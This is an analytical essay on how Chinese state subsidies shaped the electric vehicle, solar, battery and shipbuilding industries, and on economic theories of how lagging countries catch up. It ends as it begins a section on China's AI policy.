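Subsidies had also attracted many new companies. Toh (2016), in *China Toughens Up on Producing Fewer, Better Electric Car Makers*, described a gold rush among unknown start-ups, which the government was already trying to slow with stricter licensing. The number of companies still grew quickly. China had 486 electric vehicle manufacturers in March 2019, more than three times as many as two years earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Shakeout looms for China’s electric car market* (2019). City governments encouraged the growth because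 they wanted local success stories (TechNode, 2019).

The government then cut the subsidies sharply. From June 2019, cars with a range above 400 kilometres got half as much as before, and cars with a range of only 250 kilometres got nothing. Some cities withdrew their own subsidies at the same time and spent the money on chargers. TechNode (2019) reported that the combined cut reached almost 70% in some cases. In July, sales of new energy vehicles fell for the first time in two years.

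ChinaTalk counts about 500 electric vehicle ventures that started between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies shrank and competition intensified. Both numbers are rough, and sources differ on what counts as an EV company. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 200 producers in 2024, while ChinaTalk counts 129 remaining electric and hybrid brands. Even the higher figure implies that most of the companies from the boom disappeared.

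Some survivors had help from local governments. In 2020 the city of Hefei put ¥5 billion into the carmaker NIO for a 17% stake in its core business, and sold most of the stake two years later. The central government also ended purchase subsidies later than planned. It reduced them in 2022 and stopped them in 2023, but kept an exemption from sales tax. Electric vehicle sales rose from a little over a million in 2020 to well over ten million in 2024. In 2025 electric cars made up more than half of Chinese car sales for the first time, according to the IEA.

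The industry grew without becoming very profitable, because companies had built far more capacity than Chinese buyers could absorb and cut prices to keep their factories running. Analysts expect only 15 of the 129 remaining brands to be financially viable by 2030.

Low prices at home gave carmakers a strong reason to sell abroad. Exports grew from less than 1% of the electric cars made in China in 2019 to about 16%, or more than 2.5 million cars, in 2025. Foreign brands made most of these exports at first, but Chinese manufacturers' share rose from less than two in five in 2021 to four in five in 2025. That year BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars worldwide and Tesla sold 1.64 million.

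Chinese carmakers now have production costs about 35% below those in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). They have also come to depend on exports. In the first half of 2026, China's total car sales fell by over 20% while its electric car exports rose by over 120%. Not all of the exported cars had found buyers, and more than a million electric cars shipped over the previous 18 months had yet to appear in foreign sales figures.

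### What the support cost

The best-known estimate of Chinese support for electric vehicles is $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, which Scott Kennedy calculated in CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024). It covers five kinds of support:

- rebates for buyers
- exemption from the 10% sales tax
- public spending on infrastructure, mainly chargers
- research programmes for carmakers
- government purchases of electric vehicles

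The rebates and the tax exemption account for the vast majority.

Kennedy leaves out city rebates, local governments' investments in carmakers, and cheap land, electricity and credit. The car industry borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for business loans. He also leaves out subsidies to the rest of the supply chain, including batteries. The battery maker CATL alone reported $809 million in government subsidies for 2023, up from $77 million in 2018. Kennedy thinks the missing items could together rival what he counted, which is why people usually quote the figure as "at least" $230 billion.

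But the estimate may be too high for what it does cover. China's tax authority reported that the sales tax exemption cost $17.2 billion in 2023, while Kennedy's method gives $39.6 billion. The gap is similar for 2022. Using the official numbers for just those two years would lower the total to about $191 billion. The authority hasn't explained its assumptions or published figures for earlier years, so it is hard to say which total is more accurate.

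The early years are uncertain too. Kennedy's estimate averages $6.7 billion a year for 2009 to 2017. Jin and colleagues cite at least $1.9 billion in central government subsidies for the whole of 2009 to 2016. Their measure is much narrower, but the difference is still large.

By Kennedy's figures, about three-quarters of the money came after 2017, when China already had the largest market. Spending on rebates and tax exemptions rises with every car sold, so the total partly reflects the industry's success. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 tax credit then available to many American buyers. Over the whole period, total support fell from more than 40% of the industry's sales to 11.4%.

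### Solar began with foreign customers

Chinese solar companies exported panels before they had a large market at home. In the early 2000s, European governments offered feed-in tariffs, which guarantee solar power producers a fixed, above-market price for their electricity. This created demand for panels, which Chinese companies could meet without inventing much because they could buy production equipment from Europe, the US and Japan. Cheap land from governments in China and cheap loans from state-owned banks helped them pay for factories.

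The companies' dependence on foreign buyers became a problem when European governments cut their support for solar power. The US then imposed duties on Chinese solar products in 2012, and the EU followed in 2013. China had already begun to create demand at home. It subsidised installations from 2009 and introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011, which made solar projects a predictable investment for power companies and gave panel makers another market.

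Costs fell as output grew, partly through learning by doing, the tendency of a producer's unit cost to fall as its cumulative output rises. Chinese companies also made the materials and components, such as refined silicon, as well as the finished panels, so savings at each stage added up. As solar power got cheaper, in 2018 the government started replacing the feed-in tariff with auctions in which developers compete on price.

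Panel makers kept building anyway, which led to overcapacity, meaning they could make more panels than they could sell at prices that covered their costs. Prices for Chinese panels fell by 60% between 2022 and 2024, and investment in new solar factories in 2025 was 80% below its 2023 peak. Yet Rhodium Group found that completing all the projects already under construction or announced would more than double China's capacity to make solar cells.

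### Batteries came from phones and music players

China's battery makers were competitive before there was much of an electric car market. BYD made batteries for Motorola, Philips and Panasonic. ATL, from which CATL emerged in 2011, first made batteries for MP3 players and later for Apple's iPhone. By 2010 about a third of the world's lithium-ion battery exports came from China.

Electric cars gave these companies a far bigger market, since one car battery stores as much energy as thousands of phone batteries. Purchase subsidies created the demand, and the approved list steered most of it to Chinese suppliers. Provincial governments added grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and money from government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, usually through other funds. Batteries make up roughly 30% of the cost of an electric car, so cheaper batteries also helped Chinese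 carmakers.

CATL and BYD together had 55.6% of the world market for EV batteries in 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *Global EV battery installations hit 1,187 GWh in 2025* (2026). Their combined share fell to 54% in the first ten months of 2026, mainly because smaller Chinese companies were growing faster. EVE Energy's volume, for example, rose by 68.5%, compared with 12.1% for BYD.

Battery makers also built too many factories, and in 2023 they used less than 40% of China's capacity to make cells. The government tried to create more demand by requiring new wind and solar projects to include energy storage from 2022, but developers installed poor-quality batteries and barely used them. It dropped the rule in February 2025 and turned to market-based payments for storage. Storage has since become the main reason to build new battery factories, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the investment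 announced in 2025.

### The EV method

Private companies built much of China's lead, sometimes against official resistance. The first research money for electric vehicles went largely to state-owned carmakers such as FAW, Dongfeng and SAIC. But private firms like BYD, Geely and Great Wall were nimbler, and CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* argues that they forced policymakers to adapt. Later entrants such as Xiaomi and XPeng came from the technology industry, because an electric motor is much easier to master than a modern petrol engine.

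Timing helped as well. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that China's policies coincided with advances in battery technology, and that many established foreign carmakers had dismissed electric cars until recently. Chinese companies therefore had several years in which their strongest potential rivals put little effort into electric cars.

The three industries developed in a broadly similar way, and "the EV method" is a convenient name for the sequence:

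1. The central government names an industry in its plans, which signals to banks and local officials that it wants money to go there.
2. Provinces and cities compete to build up local companies with land, loans and investment.
3. The state guarantees demand through its own purchases, subsidies or rules, so companies can sell a product that few people would otherwise buy yet.
4. Many more companies enter than the market can support.
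5. Competition and rising output push down costs.
6. Support shrinks, and weaker companies close or merge.
7. The survivors export, with low costs and spare capacity.

The order varied, most obviously in solar, where exports came before strong demand at home. Consolidation is the least dependable step. Kennedy thinks Chinese support typically lasts too long and reaches too many companies. Carmakers and panel makers expanded heavily abroad while there was still a glut at home. The government has campaigned against the resulting price wars, but Rhodium Group finds that the campaign has weakened and policies for closing surplus factories are disappearing under the new Five-Year Plan.

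## How much of that lead did the state create?

City subsidies probably explain a little under half of the growth of China's solar industry between 2006 and 2020, and purchase subsidies seem to have brought electric car adoption forward by about three years. There is weaker evidence that state support made companies more productive or that its benefits to China were worth the cost.

### What would have happened anyway

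An industry that grew with subsidies might have grown without them. European governments were already paying for solar power when Chinese companies started making panels, and BYD was selling batteries to phone makers before China had an electric car market. To measure a policy's effect, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

People also tend to remember industrial policy's successes more than its failures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes industrial policy, argues that Chinese failures greatly outnumber successes in aircraft and semiconductors. Within shipbuilding alone, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, found that government programmes had mixed success, sometimes even in making the industry grow.

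Western observers have misjudged an Asian industrial policy before. In the 1980s many of them credited Japan's rapid growth to skilful officials. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) recounts that economists later found no relationship between the support Japanese industries received and their productivity growth. Much of the money had gone to weak companies with good political connections.

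Economists have become more favourable to industrial policy since then, partly because their methods have improved. Older research mostly looked at whether support and growth were correlated. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) conclude in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that the newer, more rigorous studies offer "a more positive take" on the whole. For China, though, the verdict depends on whether success is measured by output and market share, by better technology, or by whether the benefit to the country exceeded the cost.

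### Output and market share

Chinese industrial policy is most successful at raising output. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compares cities that introduced solar subsidies with cities that never did. The data cover 358 cities and 1,718 solar manufacturers from 2004 to 2020. By 2020, 43 cities had introduced subsidies. For each group of cities that started in the same year, the paper builds a comparison group from cities that never did, weighted so that its solar industry had followed a similar path until then. It attributes any later difference to the subsidies.

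Subsidies increased the number of solar companies in a city by about 21% and their combined revenue by about RMB 371 million a year. The effects were still visible 13 years later. In a July 2026 update, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that solar revenue, patents and exports also rose in adjacent cities. This suggests that the subsidies added to China's solar industry as a whole, rather than just moving business from one city to another.

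To estimate the national effect, the paper models the whole industry without the subsidies. In that model, revenue still grew by about 270% between 2006 and 2020, mainly because demand for energy was rising in China and abroad. The subsidies added 230 percentage points. The paper puts their share of revenue growth at 38%, but it seems to divide by the final level of revenue instead of the growth. Dividing 230 by the total growth of 500 points gives 46%.

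The paper also attributes half of the fall in solar prices to the subsidies. That result is less convincing, because prices in the model fall by only 50%, while the actual world price of panels fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. The paper leaves out national policies such as the feed-in tariff, so the Chinese state's full contribution could be larger.

*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates that without subsidies, Chinese buyers would have bought 2.8 million electric cars in 2024 if lower sales had slowed the fall in battery costs, and 1.8 million if carmakers had also offered fewer models. Adoption would have run about three years late. The market was growing so fast that this delay would have greatly reduced sales in any one year.

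Shipbuilding is a useful comparison because China supported it in much the same way, but against strong rivals in South Korea and Japan. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that between 2006 and 2013, subsidies worth RMB 624 billion ($91 billion) made China's share of the world market 42% larger than it would otherwise have been. About 70% of the extra output displaced production at shipyards in other countries. South Korea's share fell from 48% to 39%.

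Nobody publishes the size of these shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred it from data on individual shipyards, mainly by comparing Chinese yards' costs before and after the policies began. If something else made Chinese yards cheaper after 2005, they would have counted some of that saving as a subsidy.

### Better technology

Subsidies can improve technology by paying for research, but they can also do it just by raising output, through learning by doing. The usual formula is Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s:

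cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how quickly the unit cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the share of the cost saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.139, the learning rate is 9.2%.

Suppose a company has made 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries and its cost is now $200 per kilowatt-hour. Without a subsidy, it will make another 10 GWh over the next two years, which doubles its total to 20 GWh and lowers its cost to $182. With a subsidy for car buyers, it makes 30 GWh over the same two years, which takes its total to 40 GWh and lowers its cost to $165. The $17 difference is worth about $1,000 on a car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, and the company keeps this advantage after the subsidy ends. Cheaper batteries then help sell more cars, which gives the company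 more experience.

The next doubling would take another 40 GWh, so a subsidy of a given size buys much less learning later on.

The size of this effect depends on the learning rate, which is easy to overestimate. Battery output rose and costs fell over the same years, so a simple calculation counts everything else that made batteries cheaper as learning. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* fits the formula to battery costs and the number of electric cars worldwide from 2013 to 2024, and gets a learning rate of 22.8%. It uses 18%, a typical figure from earlier research, for its main results.

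*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much lower rate of 7.5% after accounting for general technical progress, factory size and material prices. A revised version raises the estimate to 9.2%. In the example above, a rate of 18% instead of 9.2% would raise the saving per car from about $1,000 to almost $1,800.

Their study covers electric car sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers estimated them from car prices and a model of the profit margins that carmakers and their suppliers could charge. A company with low costs also sells more batteries and so gains more experience, so the researchers used differences in subsidies between countries to isolate the effect of experience on costs. A battery maker whose customers sold cars where subsidies were generous gained experience faster, for reasons unrelated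 to its own efficiency. If its costs then fell faster too, learning is the likely explanation.

In the earlier version, learning in battery production explained 35.5% of the fall in costs and industry-wide technical progress explained 39.9%. The learning share matters most for explaining China's lead, because a company's own experience helps its country get ahead, unlike progress that every company shares.

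Learning also made the subsidies far more effective. Purchase subsidies around the world would have raised electric car sales by about 30% without learning, but the two together raised them by 170%. These figures include American and European subsidies as well as Chinese ones, and the data end before China's export boom.

Solar technology improved too. Solar companies in subsidised cities increased their patenting by 64%, from about 13 to 21.5 patents a year in the average city. China grants many patents of little value, but the increase was about as large when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited. Production subsidies led to more patents for improvements in manufacturing, as one would expect if companies learn by doing.

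In shipbuilding, by contrast, the researchers found no evidence that shipyards learned from the industry's growing experience, probably because most yards built already mature types of ship. The researchers couldn't test this for the most advanced ships because Chinese yards had few orders for them.

The results for Chinese companies in general are worse. Branstetter, Li and Ren studied the direct subsidies that non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen reported from 2007 to 2018. The total grew from $4 billion to $29 billion. Less productive companies tended to get more, and companies' productivity grew more slowly after they received the money. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment were not linked to faster productivity growth later. Employment did rise, but the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions brief *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity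 Growth in China?* notes that the increase later faded.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis "largely descriptive". Officials may give money to companies already in trouble, which would probably have had slow productivity growth anyway. The data also omit cheap loans and land. Still, if direct subsidies usually made Chinese companies more productive, a sample this broad should show some sign of it.

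### Did China get its money's worth?

China's shipbuilding subsidies mostly did not pay off. Each yuan of subsidy increased the long-run profits of Chinese shipyards by only 0.18 yuan, or 0.24 yuan including the benefit to Chinese shipowners. The extra ships also lowered freight rates by about 6%, which increased China's trade by an estimated $144 billion a year. Some of that would count as a gain to China, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

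Solar subsidies look far better at first. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues find that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 of benefit, or $3.24 including the value of lower carbon emissions. *Ray of Hope?*, their VoxChina summary of the research, describes the subsidies as "an investment that paid for itself".

But the $1.65 is extra revenue, while the shipbuilding figure is extra profit. If a panel maker earns $1.65 and spends $1.60 on wages and materials, its profit is five cents. The solar researchers count the full amount because most of the spending stays in China, but some of those workers and materials would have been useful in other industries. Measured by revenue, China's production and investment subsidies for shipbuilding returned about 1.5 yuan per yuan of subsidy, close to the solar result. The two industries may therefore differ less in value for money than they first appear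 to.

China captured 92.6% of the worldwide gain from its electric car subsidies, after subtracting their cost, while the EU captured only 26% of the gain from European subsidies. China imported few electric cars, and most of its carmakers bought Chinese batteries.

The approved battery list, which in effect excluded foreign suppliers, had more mixed results. It moved production from Japanese and South Korean companies to Chinese ones that had higher costs at the time, so Chinese car buyers paid more. Other countries lost $5.88 billion. China gained overall only because battery makers still had a lot to learn. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the same policy would have left China worse off if it had started in 2021 instead of 2016.

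*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that industrial policy across the whole economy costs China about 4% of GDP a year. This includes cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries. Some of that money pays for useful factories and research.

The IMF paper separately estimates that industrial policy lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2% because it keeps workers and capital in less productive uses. Subsidies lead companies to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulations hold production back. Garcia-Macia and colleagues conclude that China should scale back its industrial policy, which is also the IMF's official advice.

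### What worked and what wasted money

In shipbuilding, most of the money went to the least effective kind of support.

| Type of subsidy | Cost (billion yuan) | Extra profit per yuan, if used alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry, such as cheap land for new shipyards | 431 | 0.32 |
| Production, such as cheap steel and export credit | 156 | 0.50 |
| Investment, such as cheap long-term loans | 37 | 0.74 |

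Entry subsidies attracted small, inefficient shipyards, many of which closed after the financial crisis. Investment and production subsidies went mostly to more efficient yards and helped them grow. The combined return of 0.18 is lower than the return on any single type of subsidy because the subsidies made each other less effective. For example, entry subsidies brought in weak companies, and the other subsidies kept them in business.

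Poor timing also reduced the return on the subsidies. The government paid out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when shipyards were already busy and expanding was expensive. Production and investment subsidies returned 0.38 yuan per yuan in the boom, compared with 0.70 in the slump that followed. Subsidy programmes worked best when they lasted three to five years, because longer ones protected weak companies.

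For solar, research subsidies appear to give the best value. According to the model, spending most of the same budget on research would have returned $5.24 per dollar, compared with $1.69 for production subsidies alone and $1.04 for subsidies to buyers. But no city subsidised research without also subsidising production, and the model assumes a research subsidy of 75%, about six times the actual rate. The ranking is probably right, but the $5.24 figure is close to a guess.

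The case for subsidizing buyers is stronger in batteries, where extra sales led to learning. Comparisons between cities may also understate how much these subsidies helped the solar industry, because a city that pays its residents to install panels often helps manufacturers elsewhere.

Choosing which companies to support is hard even with good information. In 2013 the government began drawing up a list of shipyards to prioritise for support. Supporting the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 0.71 yuan per yuan spent, almost twice as much as supporting all yards. Only 31 of the 56 yards the government chose were among the most profitable, and its list favoured state-owned companies.

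Local governments also waste money by copying each other. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that companies in cities that imitate other cities' policies have lower revenue, profits and productivity. Companies also increasingly pay brokers a commission to find and apply for subsidies, often without changing their business plans, according to interviews that Branstetter and his co-authors conducted with consultants and managers in three eastern cities.

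## When does a lagging country catch up?

A lagging country can catch up if it has access to the leader's knowledge and has people and companies able to use it. But it can't overtake the leader only by borrowing that knowledge. Countries that did overtake the leader usually moved early into a new technology, or learned to produce an existing one faster and more cheaply.

### The advantages of coming late

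In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the best-known account of why being behind can help. He argued that once the poorer countries of nineteenth-century Europe started to industrialise, they often grew faster than England had and used different methods.

Latecomers caught up partly because they could buy the newest equipment straight away, while companies in the leading country still had old plants to use up. German blast furnaces soon became better than English ones, and by the early twentieth century furnaces in southern Russia, which was even further behind, were starting to outstrip Germany's. The latecomers' plants were also bigger. British steelworks built in the 1890s were a quarter to a third the size of their German competitors.

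Big plants needed more capital than private investors in a poor country could easily raise. Gerschenkron argued that other institutions could provide it instead. The further behind a country was, the more its government had to do. According to Fishlow's (2003) review of the book, England industrialised through the market, Germany relied on large banks, and Russia, the furthest behind of the three, relied on the state.

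Latecomers did better at some things than others. They were slow to learn to make machine tools, which took very specialised skills. It is much easier to buy a modern furnace than to gain the experience needed to design one.

Gerschenkron built his theory mostly from countries that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to failure. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, notes that the theory can attribute a failed catch-up only to the right institutions somehow not appearing. Fishlow adds that the theory gives too little attention to the interest groups that try to control an interventionist state. This is a serious weakness in applying it to China, where less productive companies have tended to get more of the subsidies.

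### Why some followers converge

The economist Moses Abramovitz explained the advantage of backwardness through the age of the technology in a country's machines. When a company in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when new, it gains 20 years of technical progress. If a follower's 20-year-old machine was already 15 years out of date when new, replacing it with today's best gains 35 years. These jumps get smaller as the follower modernises, so catch-up tends to slow down by itself.

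Not every poor country catches up. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, attributed the difference to "social capability", meaning education, experience of running large organisations, financial institutions that can raise large-scale capital, and openness to new companies and products. A country has the best chance of growing quickly when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability was or how to measure it, which makes it easy to use as an explanation after the fact.

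Abramovitz tested the idea on labour productivity in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. Countries that started with lower productivity generally grew faster. The rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. But all 16 countries had industrialised successfully, and he thought a broader sample would probably have shown less convergence.

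The followers also converged on each other much more than on the leader. On average, the other countries made no net gain on the United States in more than a century. Abramovitz thought this was partly because the technology of the period favoured large-scale production and heavy use of natural resources, and the United States had a huge home market and plenty of land and minerals. China now has a huge home market too.

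Poor countries can also fail to keep up. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* models a developing economy that combines technology from abroad with skills built at home. Depending on its policies and starting point, the economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a low level of technology, however far the frontier moves.

### What borrowing alone can achieve

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps gave a simple formula for the gap that remains when a follower is good at borrowing technology. They started with evidence that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, and proposed that educated managers do the same in other industries.

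Let T be the frontier level of technology, which grows at a constant rate λ, and let A be the follower's level. The follower's growth rate is

growth of A = Φ × (T − A) / A

Here Φ is the speed of absorption. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy and the faster it grows. If it grows faster than the frontier, the gap shrinks and its growth slows, until both grow at the rate λ. Setting the follower's growth rate equal to λ and rearranging gives the ratio at which they settle:

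T / A = 1 + λ / Φ

Since the frontier grows exponentially, the backward-looking gap, or lag, is then

lag = ln(1 + λ / Φ) / λ

This last formula follows directly from Nelson and Phelps's, though they don't give it. Their T was the best technology that existing knowledge would allow, not another country's level, and their Φ depended on education. To apply the model to China and the US, we have to let T stand for the American level of technology and Φ for everything that affects how quickly Chinese companies can learn from that technology, including how much access they have to it.

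Nobody has measured λ or Φ for AI, so the numbers here are illustrative. If λ is 1 a year, the frontier level grows about 2.7-fold each year.

| Growth of the frontier (λ) | Speed of absorption (Φ) | Frontier level divided by follower's (T/A) | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 6 months |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.33 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 5 months |

Halving the speed of absorption increases the lag from about six months to about ten. The lag less than doubles because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

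In the last row, the frontier grows twice as fast, and the lag gets slightly shorter in months even though the follower ends up much further below the frontier. This may be why China's lag in December 2026 looked small in months but large in points.

The model also shows why a shrinking gap is weak evidence that the follower will overtake the leader. With the values in the first row of the table, a follower that starts 19 months behind is a little under nine months behind after six months. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, the follower would draw level in another five months. But in the model, the lag is still almost seven months after a year, and it never falls below six.

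The follower can't pass the leader, however fast it absorbs technology. As its technology level A approaches the frontier T, less is left to copy, and at A = T its growth would stop. The gap closes completely only if the frontier stops moving.

Copying can bring the follower close to the leader, but to get ahead it needs a source of growth that doesn't depend on the gap. The model has none, so suppose the follower's own inventions would raise its level at a rate g even with nothing left to copy. The ratio then settles at 1 + (λ − g) / Φ. If g is 0.4 in the first row of the table, the lag falls from six months to four. It reaches zero only when g equals λ, and the follower moves ahead only when g is greater than λ, meaning that it invents faster than the leader.

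Even that version slightly overstates the follower's advantage, because it assumes the leader learns nothing from the follower. Abramovitz pointed out that as the gap narrows, the leader can borrow more and more from its pursuers.

### How leaders lose their lead

Followers sometimes overtake leaders, which a theory based only on borrowing can't explain. Abramovitz's example was the United States, which passed Britain in productivity towards the end of the nineteenth century. In 1988 Carlota Perez and Luc Soete proposed that the best openings for latecomers, which they called "windows of opportunity", come when the dominant technology of a whole economy changes. A latecomer that adopts the new technology early can overtake countries that have invested heavily in the old one.

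The leading country has more wealth and skill, but its companies may still have good reasons to wait before adopting a new technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) argues that this is because a new technology often starts out worse than a mature one. In the eighteenth century, the Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in cotton spinning, so the somewhat poorer English moved into it.

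Their argument depends on wages. Suppose a worker in the leading country produces 100 units a day with the old technology, a worker in either country would produce 75 with the new one, and wages are 1.5 times as high in the leading country. Switching would raise labour costs per unit by a third for the leader's companies, so they keep the old technology. A company in the follower country pays lower wages, so it can use the new technology and still have labour costs per unit about 11% below the leader's.

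The follower's companies then learn by doing. The new technology has much more room to improve than the old one, which is near its limit, so their output per worker eventually passes 100 and keeps rising. By then the leader has no experience with the new technology.

In the model, each company in the leading country acts in its own interest by not switching to the new technology. What one company learns spreads to every other company in the same country, so none has a reason to bear the early losses of switching for the benefit of all. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could pay companies to switch.

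For this to happen, they list four conditions:

- Wages must be much higher in the leading country.
- The new technology must look worse at first to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
- The new technology must eventually be much more productive.

When Brezis and colleagues wrote their paper, many people expected Japan to be the next country to benefit. Japan's GDP per person had risen from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979, and the paper suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japan's GDP per person never passed the American level after adjusting for differences in prices.

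*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) applies the idea of windows to single industries and adds two kinds that don't need a new technology. The first comes from changes in demand, such as the appearance of a large group of new customers who want cheap cars. A recession can also open this kind of window, because established companies are in trouble and entering the industry costs less. This fits the finding that China's shipbuilding subsidies returned nearly twice as much per yuan in the slump as in the boom. Governments can open the second kind by changing the rules or supporting domestic companies.

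A window of opportunity gives a lagging country a chance to catch up, but the outcome also depends on how companies, universities, banks and governments on both sides respond. Leaders sometimes fall into what Lee and Malerba call "incumbent traps", where success makes them slow to notice new technologies or customers. Many latecomers also fail to catch up. Ireland's software industry, for example, gained on the American one for a while and then fell back.

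In simulations by Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), the old leader sometimes kept its position or won it back. The outcome depended partly on how disruptive the new technology was and how strongly companies were tied to the old one. The model can produce almost any outcome depending on the assumptions, so it is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting who will win.

### Petrol cars, airliners and electric cars

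In China's petrol-car joint ventures, foreign companies got access to Chinese customers and were supposed to pass on their technology to state-owned partners. CSIS finds that the policy instead entrenched China's dependence on foreign brands and on the petrol engine. The Chinese partners had unusually close access to the leading carmakers' knowledge, but they could sell a foreign brand's cars without learning to design their own. By 2006, according to Schindowski and colleagues, the government had concluded that trading market access for technology was no longer useful, and it turned to "indigenous innovation".

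Catching up in commercial aircraft has been even harder. China abandoned its first large airliner, the Y-10, and set up the state-owned manufacturer COMAC in 2008 to try again. COMAC's main product, the C919, still depends on Western parts, and COMAC makes far fewer aircraft than Boeing or Airbus. Aviation has had decades of political support and China is one of the world's largest markets for aircraft, so a lack of money or customers can't explain the lag.

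CSIS puts more weight on how slowly aircraft makers learn. They build few planes, each extremely complex, and safety rules make mistakes very costly. Engineers at Boeing and Airbus learned much of what they know through decades of practice and can't easily write it down. Western export controls limit what COMAC can get from abroad. The large state-owned companies that dominate Chinese aviation also have rigid hierarchies and aren't very open to foreign expertise.

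Latecomers can sometimes succeed in aircraft, though. Brazil became a leader in mid-sized jets through a single company, Embraer. Its jets were smaller than the C919, so it didn't have to compete with Boeing and Airbus in their main market.

Electric cars suited a latecomer much better. They met three of the four conditions for leapfrogging: they looked worse than petrol cars at first, experience with engines helped little in building them, and batteries could still improve a lot. The fourth condition, low wages, mattered less than in the theory because subsidies also helped Chinese companies sell a product that wasn't yet competitive. Carmakers could put large numbers of cars on the road, find out what went wrong and fix it in the next model.

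Wages probably don't explain why foreign carmakers hesitated, either. Economists who study competition between companies argue that an established company has less to gain from a new product that replaces one it already profits from. Brezis and colleagues contrast this explanation with their own. It fits Tesla's history better than wages do, because Tesla paid American wages but had no petrol cars to protect, and it moved early. A leading country can therefore produce its own challengers, if new companies are free to enter and can raise money.

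The three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. But all three had state support, so it can't be enough by itself, and neither can a large home market or close contact with foreign companies.

### How South Korea took over memory chips

South Korea overtook Japan in memory chips without waiting for a new technology. American companies led the industry until Japanese ones passed them around 1980. Samsung became the largest producer in 1993, and South Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1999. Shin found no further change of leader by 2015.

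Chipmakers trying to catch up had hardly any of the advantage that German steelmakers had enjoyed. A new generation of chips arrived every three to four years, and both leaders and followers had to replace their equipment each time, so nobody was stuck with old plants for long. Japanese and then Korean companies followed the leader's technical path but moved along it faster. At one stage they developed two generations of chips at once. They also invested heavily, brought new factories up to full output quickly, and kept improving the production process to cut costs and raise quality.

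Heavy investment and fast production worked only in memory chips, which need more capital and less design work than other chips. They were evidently not enough to displace a leader whose strength was design. Microprocessors depend much more on design, and Intel kept the lead it had held since it created the first one in 1971. American companies also kept their lead in designing specialised chips.

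Shin also measures leadership by market share, which doesn't always go to the company with the best technology. In the 2000s Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations of flash memory, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and took the lead in the market. Lee and Malerba define leadership mainly by dominance of the world market too. Most of this research is therefore better evidence of how a country comes to sell the most than of how it comes to have the most capable product.

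### The conditions for catching up and overtaking

Six conditions recur in these theories and cases. Researchers have mostly studied industries where the leader did change, so meeting all six may not guarantee that a country catches up. Not all six are necessary either, since South Korea caught up without one of them.

1. Access to the leader's knowledge, through imported equipment, foreign partners, publications, experienced staff or the products themselves.
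2. The capacity to absorb it, which takes skilled people and companies with a reason to learn.
3. A technological break that makes the leader's experience less valuable. Without one, the follower has to improve faster than the leader on the same path, as Samsung did.
4. Protected or large demand, so that companies can sell products that aren't yet as good as the leader's.
5. Fast feedback, so that they can find and correct mistakes cheaply and often.
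6. Finance that lasts through years of losses, from the state, banks or patient investors.

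## What is the Chinese state trying to do in AI?

The Chinese government is mainly trying to get AI used throughout the economy. It also wants Chinese companies to build world-class models, but it leaves most of that work to them and puts its most intense effort into chips. Some analysts think the government cares more about frontier AI than this suggests.

### From a national plan to 584 local ones

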